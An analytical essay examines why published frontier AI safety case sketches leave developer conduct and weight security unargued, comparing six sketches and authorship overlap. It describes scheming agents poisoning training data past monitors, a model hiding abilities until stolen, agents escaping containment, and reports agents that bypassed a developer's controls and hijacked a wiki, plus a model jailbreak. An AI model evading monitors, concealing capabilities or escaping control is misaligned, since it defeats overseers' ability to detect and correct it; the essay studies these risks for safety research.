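# Why frontier AI safety case sketches omit organisational and security premises: missing evidence, regulatory remit or developer incentive

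## Safety cases, sketches and omitted premises

A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that it is safe enough to use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The method entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes its spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and military aircraft. Since 2024, researchers have proposed using it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written the idea into their safety frameworks, their standing policies for managing severe risks across all their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since listed safety cases among the new processes that slow its releases.

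Much of the public work on frontier AI safety cases consists of sketches, which are partial or hypothetical cases that show what an argument might look like. They contain detailed arguments about what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. They seldom contain arguments that the developer will follow its own procedures, or that its systems and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are secure, though the conclusion depends on both. These gaps could come from missing evidence, from the absence of anyone responsible for asking about them, or from the developers' own interests. The cause matters in practice because research would close a gap due to missing evidence but do little about the other two kinds.

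### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) emphasises outcomes. The developer must explain why its tests and practices leave the risk acceptably low, and a list of tests or a checklist of good practice is not enough. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

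*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a case that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. One branch begins with the claim (a statement about the world) that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in the software of critical infrastructure. Nobody can check that directly, so the template substitutes a checkable claim, that the model scores below the apprentice's baseline on a set of flaw-finding exercises. The argument is the step from the checkable claim to the original one. (Other writers use "argument" for the whole structure of claims.) The step holds only if the exercises resemble the real work closely enough, and that condition is a side-claim, which needs its own support. The evidence is whatever bears on the checkable claim, such as the scores, transcripts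 of the runs and an independent review.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. One that Goemans and colleagues name for this branch is that evaluators under commercial pressure could pick exercises the model does badly on. The last part is the scope, the conditions under which the case holds. For instance, a case might hold while customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, but not if the developer lets people download it.

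That defeater concerns the people who chose the tests, not the model. In AI safety cases, claims about test scores often depend on claims about whoever chose the tests.

### Sketches and cases that somebody decides on

Where safety cases are an established tool, the developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for errors, and a decision-maker approves or rejects it. The decision-maker may be a company's board. Buhl and colleagues note that for nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways, it is a regulator, which must approve the case before it grants a licence.

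A sketch goes through none of this. Buhl and colleagues include one in their paper. It requires the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one in ten million, then argues that the system falls short of a series of dangerous capabilities. They do not claim that such a case would be sound, "even for near-term systems". In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests AI models, said that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the time, so its researchers would sketch the arguments and evidence that particular safety methods might call for. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, separates sketches, which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, from templates, which are rough arguments for others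 to fill in. The difference matters little for omissions, because nobody licenses a system based on either.

Full safety cases are still some way off. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star", and the company doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

A gap is grounds for refusal in a safety case before a regulator, but in a sketch it may only reflect the intended scope, so it would be unfair to read every such gap as carelessness. People do copy sketches, though, and a branch missing from the sketch is easy to leave out of the real case. Feakins and colleagues point out that AISI's researchers built directly on the argument types in an earlier paper by Clymer and others, and that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have drawn on this literature in their frameworks.

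### Why conduct and security are premises

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could do serious harm without its safeguards. Reduced to four lines, the argument runs:

1. Tests show that the safeguards block dangerous uses of the model.
2. The developer keeps those safeguards running, and acts in time on any warning that they are failing.
3. Nobody steals the weights.
4. Therefore deployment is safe.

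A premise is a claim that must be true for the conclusion to follow, so removing a line shows whether it is one. Without line 2, even if the tests were flawless, the developer could switch off a filter the next month to save money, or fail to act on a report that users have found a way round it. Without line 3, a thief could run a copy of the model elsewhere with no filter, even while the safeguards work perfectly on the developer's own servers. In both cases line 1 is still true but line 4 is false. Line 2 is an organisational claim, meaning a claim about how the developer will behave. Line 3 is a security claim, a category that also covers tampering with safeguards and the model's escape from the developer's test environment.

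The argument still leaves out premises. "Tests show" relies on several technical claims, for example that the testers tried as hard as real attackers would, and sketch writers spend most of their effort on these. It seems reasonable not to expect a safety case to prove every background premise, such as that the electricity will stay on. But a premise belongs in the case when it could plausibly fail and its failure would overturn the conclusion, and events in 2026 suggest that lines 2 and 3 meet both conditions.

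On 9 June Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards were meant to prevent. On 12 June the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using the model. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new system for catching jailbreaks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow, and perhaps it was, but once it was found, the pre-release tests no longer settled whether the safeguards were adequate, and a good deal depended on the response. The episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done on its own, because the government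 forced it to act.

OpenAI's troubles bear on the security claim. In July the company disclosed that agents in training had bypassed its internal controls, in an incident involving the software platform Hugging Face. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. By its own account, it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research, so it depends heavily on "security and sandboxing", where sandboxing means running a model in a sealed environment that restricts what it can reach. OpenAI's conduct as an organisation is also relevant. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity did not amount to a security incident. Whether or not that is right, an outside reviewer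 who depends on a developer to report bad news needs some reason to think that it will.

How much a safety case depends on lines 2 and 3 varies with the type of argument. Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards. If that is true, a thief gets a weak model and a lapsed filter matters less. The argument still depends partly on the developer's conduct, because Goemans and colleagues cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet and rely on the developer to watch for them and respond. Buhl and colleagues expected that, as models grew more capable, inability arguments would give way to arguments that rest on safeguards or on the model's own good behaviour. A case that rests on safeguards needs lines 2 and 3 in full.

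### Four grades of omission

Authors can leave a premise unargued in more than one way, and the ways differ in how much they tell a reader. Taking the premise that nobody steals the weights:

| Grade | What the authors do |
|---|---|
| Absent | They go from test results to the conclusion, and theft never comes up. |
| Declared out of scope | They state that the security of the weights lies outside their argument. |
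| Assumed, or named as a defeater and left unanswered | They write that they take the weights to be secure, or that theft would undo the conclusion, and go no further. |
| Stated with token evidence | They claim that the weights are secure and cite the company's security policy. |

Declaring something out of scope can be good practice. Goemans and colleagues exclude biological weapons and loss of control, which a full case would have to cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a similar limit on OpenAI's September guidelines, which apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and leave out deployment inside and outside the company. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have traditionally been separate documents, so an engineer from an older industry might see nothing odd in a safety case with no section on theft.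 Separating them works if the security case exists and somebody has read the two together.

The third grade covers two practices with much the same effect, stating a premise without evidence and naming a defeater without answering it. Goemans and colleagues several times leave a side-claim "as an assumption unsupported by evidence", usually the claim that their list of possibilities is complete. One of these, that every attack is either conventional or novel, needs no evidence because it is true by definition, but others could be false. Goemans and colleagues also name a defeater that challenges line 2 of the argument above: developers face strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market. They do not answer it, though they write that a comprehensive case should.

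The same template contains an example of token evidence. It supports the claim that the developer would respond effectively to a new kind of attack by citing an emergency protocol, a document that describes how to take the system offline quickly. A company that would never withdraw a profitable model could write the same protocol. A fair working test is that evidence is token if the developer could have produced it just as easily had the claim been false. The results of a drill would be better evidence, and Buhl and colleagues list simulation exercises that stress-test a company's plans among the possible kinds of evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise this part of the template, but for attaching evidence directly to the claim with no argument to connect them.

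A list of good procedures raises the same difficulty. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, lists the contents of the operational part of OpenAI's September guidelines, including sign-off by senior leaders, dissents, audits and the ability to pause a run. These are the right subjects for organisational claims, but listing them is not evidence that OpenAI's staff follow the procedures when a release is late.

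An open assumption lets readers see what to check, while an absent premise gives them no information. Token evidence can do more harm than either if a hurried reviewer concludes that the question is settled, so the four grades are not ordered from worst to best.

### Who writes the sketches, and three explanations

Developers, government institutes and nonprofits write most of this literature. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the models and alone hold most of the records of their own conduct and security. Government institutes such as AISI test models and do research, usually without the power to license them. Nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) neither sell models nor regulate them, and mostly need a developer's invitation to examine its internal practices. University researchers, such as Feakins and colleagues, have so far acted more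 as critics. The three groups also work together. Goemans and colleagues wrote as a joint GovAI and AISI team, and in 2024 AISI listed two frontier labs among its partners on sketches, along with GovAI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

There are three main explanations for why safety case sketches omit organisational and security premises. The tractability explanation is that no adequate evidence or method exists to support these premises, so authors leave out what they could not argue well. The mandate explanation is that no body with authority over the premises asks for them, or that it is unclear which body has that authority. The incentive explanation is that stating or testing the premises would harm the developer legally or commercially.

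More than one of these explanations could be true, and different ones may apply to different premises. The omissions may instead have spread from sketch to sketch through shared assumptions, since a small group of people wrote many of them.

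## What the published sketches leave out and the reasons they give

Six sketches from 2024 and 2025 show how authors with different employers handled organisational and security premises. They reflect how people reasoned when models were much weaker, and several authors expected their arguments to need replacing.

### The six sketches and their authors

Two of the six sketches come from a developer, Anthropic, which published three in 2024 about a future model that might be able to sabotage its developer's work. The first relies on interpretability, which here means reading the model's internal activity for signs of harmful plans. The second is about whether training rewards deception. The third is about AI control, the study of how to limit the damage a hostile model could do, and belongs with a separate group of papers. Anthropic wrote all three in the voice of an imaginary developer and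 warned that "Nothing here constitutes a commitment or a plan."

The other developer is Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out its research agenda for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, here meaning a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper outlines safety cases only briefly, so it is more useful for its account of scope than for any finished argument.

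Staff of government institutes and nonprofits wrote most of the remaining sketches. Goemans and colleagues, from GovAI and AISI, published their cyber inability template in November 2024. In the same month, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues published *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, which considers models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Most of that team worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, and others worked at AISI and Redwood Research.

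*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025) applies debate training to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In debate training, two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner, which training then rewards, in the hope that honesty is the best strategy. All four authors worked at AISI, and two also had posts at GovAI or New York University.

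*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), also from May 2025, argues that safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low when the assistant would be dangerous without them. The team came from Redwood Research, the MATS research programme, MIT and AISI.

### Whether the developer acts on a warning

Clymer and colleagues explicitly include the developer's conduct in their argument. Their claim C2 is that the assistant will not push risk above a set threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies. Other claims are needed to support these conditions. C2.1 is that developers will correct a deployment within one month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold, and C3 is that the safeguards will stay in place or improve throughout the deployment.

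Clymer and colleagues admit that the choice of a month is arbitrary, but they check it against a simulation. A red team, people the developer pays to get past its safeguards, keeps attacking throughout the deployment. In the simulation, somebody releases a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks the model for any request, and attackers take about three months to make enough progress to push the risk over the threshold. A developer that responds within one month has time to spare. If the developer spent four months arguing about the fix, the case would fail even if every technical claim in it were true.

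The only evidence for C2.1 is a reference to the developer's procedural policies, and the relevant policy is to correct dangerous deployments within one month. This repeats the claim, so it is token evidence. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse their response in drills before deployment, but the case does not include drill results as evidence.

They treat the technical side very differently. They estimate risk with a formula:

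R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts to cause harm, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower p(t) because attackers lose time on jailbreaks, and the red team's results show by how much. The formula has no term for the chance that the developer responds late, which the case deals with only through C2.1.

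The scheming report has a similar gap, and the numbers in its worked example show how much the gap could matter. An agent prepares training data inside an AI company and might try to poison it. An automated monitor misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks it flags, so about 1.5% go unnoticed. Half of those fail because of the agent's own mistakes, leaving a success rate of about 0.75%. Balesni and colleagues then state that if the agent is caught, its deployment "will be immediately shut down" and the company will investigate all the data it produced.

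They offer no evidence for this, though they say that their outline omits the evidence for all its claims. The 0.75% total includes no harm from caught attacks. If the company failed to act on one caught attack in fifty, and half of those attacks then succeeded, that would add 0.985 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 1%, and more than double the total. The one in fifty is invented, but it shows that a fairly small lapse by the company could add more risk than all the errors of the monitor and the reviewers.

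Goemans and colleagues' argument depends on the developer acting if novel cyberattacks appear. Their evidence that such attacks pose no unacceptable risk (C2.2) is that the developer monitors for them (E2.1), has a protocol for revising the safety case (E2.2), and has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline (E2.3). Both protocols are documents about what the developer intends to do. Defeater D2.1 is that harm could happen faster than the developer can notice and respond, and D2.2 concerns developers' incentives against withdrawing a model.

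Goemans and colleagues write that they "do not elaborate" on either defeater. They use the same sentence later about purely technical defeaters, such as the possibility that fine-tuning fails to bring out a model's hidden abilities. This, and the fact that they listed D2.2 at all, suggest that they were not reluctant to criticise developers.

Anthropic's interpretability sketch contains stronger promises than any of these. The imaginary developer monitors features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as deception. If features of high concern appear more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. If it catches the model attempting something extremely harmful, it also stops using closely related models and tells the public. Anthropic describes four validation steps for the sketch, which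 test whether the features detect bad behaviour and whether a blue team (defenders) can use them to catch models that a red team has deliberately corrupted. None tests whether the developer would withdraw a valuable model, so that remains an assumption.

The same developer promises never to train the model on the features, since training might teach it to hide them. Anthropic concedes that this could have serious drawbacks and asks whether a weaker promise would be enough. That is a reasonable question for a research note, but it also shows that there can be pressure to weaken a commitment before anyone has made it.

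The debate sketch depends on the developer following its deployment protocol. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and then the developer resets everything. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging research would take some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent's low error rate keeps it below Z in any one run. Resets stop the errors from adding up across runs. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and one in 1,000 is bad, which makes ten bad actions per run. If Z is 50, one run is safe. But if the developer skips four resets in a row to save time, the total reaches 50 by the end of the fifth run.

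Their defeater D4.3 covers this possibility. They write that there should "ideally" be evidence that the developer will follow the protocol, such as a commitment to regular external verification. That is more concrete than anything Goemans and colleagues suggest for D2.2. But the real evidence would be the verifier's findings, since a commitment to verification is another promise.

### Who chooses and runs the tests

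The sketches handle the conduct of testers much better. Goemans and colleagues leave defeater D2.2 unanswered, but they briefly answer D5.1, which concerns evaluators who pick tasks the model does badly on. They suggest that outsiders could validate the choice of tasks, or that the evaluators could follow a published standard.

Goemans and colleagues also mention governance audits (E8.1), which they define as audits of the developer that cover its incentive structures and who is responsible for what. Such an audit could bear directly on whether the company would withdraw a dangerous model (D2.2). But they use it only as indirect evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and do not connect it to D2.2.

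Clymer and colleagues go further, listing five pieces of evidence for the claim that red team members are at least as capable and motivated as real attackers (C2.2.1.4). For instance, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and makes sure they have no competing interest, such as shares in the company. These arrangements are hypothetical, but a reviewer could check them in contracts and payments. By comparison, the only evidence listed for the claim that the company's leaders will restrict a product within a month is the policy itself.

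Balesni and colleagues discuss the same problem, that red team members who want the model to ship may not look very hard for flaws. Possible remedies include tying their pay to the flaws they find, denying them stock options and bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. Balesni and colleagues also want the blue team, which designs the defences, to have a stake in how well those defences last. They call the right incentives for red teams an open problem.

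The report by Balesni and colleagues covers testers who go easy on a model, but it excludes the worse possibility that a developer deliberately trains a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. They say in a footnote that this might happen in practice when developers want their models to look less capable. They call the point important for trustworthy evaluations but declare it out of scope.

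The two developers say less about testers' motives. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots. Anthropic's sketches rely heavily on contests between red and blue teams and discuss how the rules could favour one side, but not what the players stand to gain or lose if the model is released.

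Sketch writers seem comfortable discussing testers' incentives. They can design a contractor's pay scheme on paper, but they can't redesign a chief executive's incentives. This may be part of why executives' incentives get so little space, though none of the writers gives it as a reason.

### Theft, tampering and escape

Balesni and colleagues are the most explicit about what they leave out. They say in their introduction that a comprehensive safety case would probably need other kinds of assurance, such as verifying weight security and protecting whistleblowers at the developer. They then restrict the report to arguments based on evaluations, which makes this an omission of the "declared out of scope" kind.

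Balesni and colleagues later treat weight security as an assumption behind arguments from control measures. They say that security must match the likely attackers, including nation states, human insiders and the AI itself. Arguments that the model has good aims also need the weights to be secure, since anyone who obtained them could retrain the model. Balesni and colleagues refer readers to a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for advice on securing model weights, but add that protecting the weights is not enough to secure the whole system.

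Goemans and colleagues drew on the same RAND report, but for its categories of attacker, which range from amateurs to well-resourced states. Their template does not mention theft of the model. This omission does little harm to most of an inability argument, but the branch on novel attacks relies on taking the model offline as a last resort. Goemans and colleagues point out that this does not work for an openly released model, which people can copy and redistribute. It would not work for a stolen model either, so weight security is an unstated premise of that branch.

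The debate sketch claims that a few errors cannot cause disaster, "assuming sufficient security in the environment implementation". Buhl and colleagues divide the agent's possible routes to harm into falsifying research, smuggling malicious code out with its results, and escaping from the data centre. They argue against the first but leave out the other two, both matters of security, "for simplicity", saying that similar or other arguments could deal with them. In a footnote, they add that the case might need evidence that the agent will not tamper with the protocol, for example by switching off its own continuing training.

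The debate sketch omits an argument about the offline data centre, which is reasonable for a paper about a training method because the extra pages wouldn't have helped anyone understand debate. But the finished argument would then depend on a premise that has since looked doubtful in practice. OpenAI's agents, which bypassed its internal controls in 2026, were in a different set-up, but they showed that containment needs its own argument. The threats in the debate sketch also all come from the agent, so it doesn't cover theft by an outsider.

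Clymer and colleagues address security in their support for C3, the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. As evidence, they refer back to the developer's procedural commitments, which raises the same difficulty as before, and state in a single sentence that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

That sentence may be true of the attackers Clymer and colleagues have in mind, novices with less than $30,000 to spend. It is less convincing about a state or criminal group that could steal the weights and pass them on to novices. It also doesn't cover insiders or the developer itself, which is best placed to remove a safeguard. The paper cites nothing to support the sentence, so C3 has only token evidence on both the organisational and the security side.

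Anthropic raises theft once, among the limitations of the control sketch. It warns that a hostile model could hide its most dangerous abilities until it was confident that somebody had stolen it, since a stolen copy would be free of the usual tests and monitoring. The interpretability sketch also depends on monitoring that a stolen copy would escape, but its list of limitations does not include theft. The sketch argues at length that the model could not undermine its own oversight without setting off the monitors, but that argument does not cover human attackers.

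Shah and colleagues treat security as a main part of their approach. To prevent misuse, they want to stop outsiders from stealing the weights and limit how many people can access them alone. Their section on securing weights covers access control, hardened environments and encrypted processing. For misaligned models, they propose treating the AI like an employee who might be a traitor, with restricted access, logs and sandboxes. Their agenda describes defences worth building, but a safety case would need evidence that a particular company had built them and that they worked.

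### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Most of the stated reasons concern the purpose of the sketch. Balesni and colleagues concentrate on evaluations because they think these would very likely be part of any case against scheming. Buhl and colleagues cite simplicity. Anthropic wanted feedback and a guide to research priorities, and notes that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. Clymer and colleagues formally include organisational claims, so they give no reason for omitting them.

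Goemans and colleagues come closest to saying that the work could not be done. They write that a comprehensive safety case does not seem feasible for a frontier model given the state of safety research, and that they chose an inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood. This explains why they did not write a complete case, but they do not say that evidence about a developer's willingness to withdraw a model would be especially hard to get.

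Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that technical work is "only half of the picture" and call governance "equally if not more important", but put it out of scope. The governance issues they exclude are those that need wider engagement from society. Their main example is a race in which one careless developer makes everyone else's restraint pointless. They also observe that an attacker who meets strong safeguards at one company can switch to another company's model. Quoted without this context, the exclusion could be mistaken for a decision to leave out the company's own conduct.

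Google DeepMind also excludes two kinds of risk. The first is structural risk, which arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and which changing any one of them would not have prevented. The company says a single developer can do little about this risk because addressing it often requires new norms or institutions. The second is harm that an AI causes by mistake, which the company expects ordinary safety engineering to make much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. Neither exclusion concerns whether Google DeepMind will follow its own safety framework, so they don't explain why it leaves that question aside. They do show a developer treating some problems as beyond its authority to solve, which is close to the mandate explanation, but those problems concern the whole industry.

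None of the stated reasons is that evidence about a developer's conduct does not exist, that no authority asks for it, or that a developer would lose by supplying it, so attributing the omissions to any of these is inference. D2.2 and D5.1 mention commercial incentives, but only as reasons a company might keep a dangerous model on the market or choose easy tests. They do not explain why Goemans and colleagues left D2.2 unanswered, and employees of GovAI and AISI would not lose sales if a model were withdrawn.

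The lists of future research are a better clue to how the authors saw their task. Goemans and colleagues end with five questions, including how to better measure how much a model helps an attacker. Buhl and colleagues end with five research areas, from improved debate protocols to the link between honesty and alignment. Neither list includes D2.2 or D4.3, although both papers present sketching as a way to find gaps that need work. The authors seem to have seen the developer's conduct as a real issue for others to study. That would fit a shortage of research methods or ordinary specialisation equally well. Balesni and colleagues are a partial exception because they call for more work on the incentives of red and blue teams and on the security of whole systems.

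### What every group omits, and where the groups differ

Developers, institute staff and nonprofit researchers all fail to give adequate evidence that the developer will act on a warning when acting is expensive. Anthropic's imaginary developer promises to act, Goemans et al. and Clymer et al. cite policies, and Balesni et al. simply assert that the developer will act. Buhl et al. note that evidence would be desirable.

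The groups differ in how openly they describe the ways a developer could fail. The institute and nonprofit authors mention companies that keep a profitable model running, pick convenient tests, train a model to look weak or drift from a protocol. The limitations that Anthropic lists are almost all technical. Where it mentions money, such as the revenue that could be lost by restricting a deployment, it treats the cost as a drawback of the method and does not consider whether it might tempt the developer to break its commitments.

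The pattern is less clear for theft of the weights. Google DeepMind discusses it most, while Goemans and colleagues, writing about cyberattacks, do not mention it, probably largely because they chose an inability argument. The differences between groups are suggestive at most, because only two of the six sketches come from developers and several people worked on more than one of the others.

The table shows how the six sketches treat four premises. "Argued" means that a sketch supports the premise with more than a promise or a bare assertion, even if the support is hypothetical. The Google DeepMind row describes the document's contents without grading them, because the document is a research agenda and does not try to prove that a particular system is safe. The Anthropic row leaves out the control sketch.

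| Sketch | The developer acts on warnings and follows its protocol | Testers are honest and motivated | Nobody steals the weights | Safeguards and test environments resist tampering and escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer, 2024) | Assumed: promises to withdraw the model and inform the public | Assumed | Absent | Argued where the model is the attacker; absent for human attackers |
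| Shah and colleagues (developer, 2025) | Industry-wide governance out of scope; the company's own conduct not covered by that exclusion | Recommends a separate red team | A section on securing weights | Proposes access control, monitoring and sandboxes |
| Goemans and colleagues (nonprofit and institute, 2024) | Token evidence: written protocols; D2.2 named and unanswered | D5.1 named, with a brief answer | Absent | Absent, and less important for an inability argument |
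| Balesni and colleagues (mainly Apollo Research, 2024) | Assumed: immediate shutdown | Argued in part; deliberate deception by the developer out of scope | Out of scope in the introduction, assumed later | Assumed for human tampering; argued in part where the model is the attacker |
| Buhl and colleagues (institute, 2025) | D4.3 named and unanswered, with external verification suggested | Absent | Absent | Assumed: a secure environment; malicious code and escape left uncovered |
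| Clymer and colleagues (nonprofit, institute and university, 2025) | Token evidence: the policies themselves | Argued, with five pieces of evidence | Token evidence: one sentence about outsiders | Token evidence: the same sentence, plus the policies |

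## What each explanation predicts, and how shared authorship weakens the test

The tractability, mandate and incentive explanations can all account, after the fact, for sketches that leave claims about the developer's conduct unsupported. But they make different predictions about who will omit premises, which ones they will omit, and what would lead them to include them again.

### Who omits, what goes and what brings it back

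If the tractability explanation is right, safety case sketches should omit the premises that nobody knows how to support and include those with good evidence, even if they embarrass somebody. The author's employer should matter little, because university researchers and developers' safety teams lack the same methods. If it does matter, outsiders should omit more, because developers hold the incident logs and minutes of release decisions that evidence about their conduct would have to come from. A new method for supporting a missing premise should bring it into the sketches within a few papers, without any change in the law.

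The mandate explanation also predicts that everyone will omit the organisational and security premises, but the evidence for them could be easy to gather. A new rule requiring these premises should lead developers to include them quickly, though the evidence they supply might be poor.

If the incentive explanation is right, developers should omit far more premises than other authors do. They should leave out the ones that are risky to put in writing, such as a promise to withdraw a product, which a customer's lawyer could later quote, even when they have good evidence for them. Better methods would do little to reduce these omissions. The effect of a new law would depend on its design, because a law that makes written admissions more dangerous should make the omissions worse.

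If the omissions instead spread by shared convention, they should follow lines of contact between authors.

| Explanation | Who omits | Which premises go | What brings them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Everyone, outsiders perhaps slightly more than developers | Those nobody knows how to support | A new method or source of evidence, even with no new law |
| Mandate | Everyone who writes without a regulator asking | Those outside every official body's remit, however easy the evidence | A rule or regulator that asks, even with no new method |
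| Incentive | Developers far more than others | Those that expose the developer to cost, even if it holds good evidence | Legal protection for candour, or a penalty for silence |
| Shared convention | Authors who work together or start from the same papers | Those missing from the early models | A respected new template, or authors from outside the group |

Sketches alone can hardly separate the tractability explanation from the mandate explanation, because both predict that everybody will omit organisational and security premises. Their predictions should differ only when a method or a law changes.

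One prediction of the tractability explanation can be checked within a single paper. The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues needs a technical premise called stability, meaning that small changes in the input probabilities do not alter the result of the reasoning that debate is meant to speed up. They are not yet sure how to support this premise, so they keep the claim in their diagram and leave its evidence box blank. They also need "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that the models are not avoiding strategies that training would reward. They do not know how to get these either, so they offer six early ideas and call for much more work.

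For technical premises, a lack of evidence led the authors to write more, but the premise that the developer will follow its deployment protocol got one sentence. If difficulty alone made premises disappear, the stability premise should have disappeared too. The tractability explanation could still hold in a weaker form, in which authors drop premises that are hard to support and that their own kind of research would not help with. That form is much closer to an explanation based on the authors' training.

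### Authors with no product to sell

If sketches omit a premise because it would hurt the seller, we would expect authors with no product to sell to include it. The four non-developer sketches that don't support the premise look like strong evidence against the incentive explanation.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much shared authorship can weaken the test. Suppose that if tractability is the cause, any author omits the premise with probability 0.9. If incentive is the cause, a developer omits it with probability 0.9 and anyone else with probability 0.3. An omission by a developer is then equally likely under both explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. An omission by anyone else is three times as likely under tractability (0.9 / 0.3 = 3). Four independent omissions by non-developers therefore favour tractability by 3⁴, or 81 to 1. If one of the four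 made the decision and the others repeated it, the ratio is 3 to 1. A reader who started with even odds would end up about 99% confident in tractability if the omissions were independent, and 75% confident if they were repeated.

A fairly small suspicion of copying does most of the damage. Let c be the probability that all four sketches reflect a single shared decision, and suppose that otherwise they are independent. The ratio becomes:

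[0.9c + 0.9⁴(1 − c)] / [0.3c + 0.3⁴(1 − c)]

The ratio drops from 81 to about 18 when c is 0.1, and to about 5 when c is 0.5. It drops steeply because four independent omissions would have less than a one in a hundred chance under the incentive explanation. Even if there is only a small chance of a shared decision, that is the more likely way for all four to have happened.

The result is just as sensitive to other inputs. The figure of 0.3 rests on the assumption that non-developers are mostly free of developers' interests, but many of them need a developer's cooperation to study its models, and some may hope to work for one. If that raises the figure to 0.6, four independent omissions favour tractability by only 5 to 1. The count of four is also debatable. In their misuse case, Clymer and colleagues state their organisational claims outright and support them with token evidence, which counts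 as omission under the definition used here. Counting it as inclusion would leave three omissions and one inclusion. An inclusion has probability 0.1 under tractability and 0.7 under incentive, so the ratio would fall to about 4 to 1 even if all four sketches were independent.

The calculation also compares only incentive and tractability. Mandate and shared convention also make non-developers likely to omit these premises, so the four sketches could be strong evidence against incentive without favouring tractability over mandate or convention.

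### How independent the authors are

The overlap in authorship is partly deliberate. In August 2024 AISI announced that it wanted to be a hub for safety case research, and it planned a series of collaborations on sketches. Its staff later co-wrote all four sketches that did not come from developers.

| Sketch | Authors working at AISI | Authors who also wrote another of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues (cyber template) | 4 of 7 | Buhl, Hilton, Irving, Korbak |
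| Balesni and colleagues (scheming) | 1 of 16 | Korbak, Clymer |
| Buhl and colleagues (debate) | 4 of 4 | Buhl, Hilton, Irving |
| Clymer and colleagues (misuse) | 3 of 6 | Clymer |

Twenty-eight people fill the 33 places on the four author lists. Three of the debate sketch's four authors had already co-written the cyber template. Tomek Korbak co-wrote the cyber template and the scheming report, and Joshua Clymer co-wrote the scheming report and the misuse case. Acknowledgements connect some of the papers that share no author. Balesni and colleagues thank Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate sketch, for detailed feedback, and Buhl and colleagues thank Clymer. The cyber template and the misuse case share no author, but AISI staff worked on both.

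The overlap extends beyond these four papers. Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents as examples of the frontier AI safety case literature, of which two are company safety frameworks and 11 are papers or posts with named authors. Nine of the 11 have at least one of Buhl, Clymer, Hilton, Irving and Korbak as an author. Irving and Korbak each appear on five, and the other three on four each. The 2024 overview by Buhl and colleagues at GovAI had five authors. Two later co-wrote the cyber template, and the other three are thanked in its acknowledgements.

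Feakins and colleagues also report that none of the work on their list had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so fast. Peer review could have given an outsider a chance to ask why the organisational premises were missing.

Developers' staff belong to the same circle. Goemans and colleagues thank Rohin Shah, Sébastien Krier and Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 research agenda, and Sandhini Agarwal, who co-wrote an OpenAI model card. Balesni and colleagues thank Shah and another of the agenda's authors, Victoria Krakovna. Their co-author David Lindner gave his affiliation as independent in 2024 and co-wrote the agenda published the following year. Buhl and colleagues thank Jonah Brown-Cohen, who also co-wrote the agenda.

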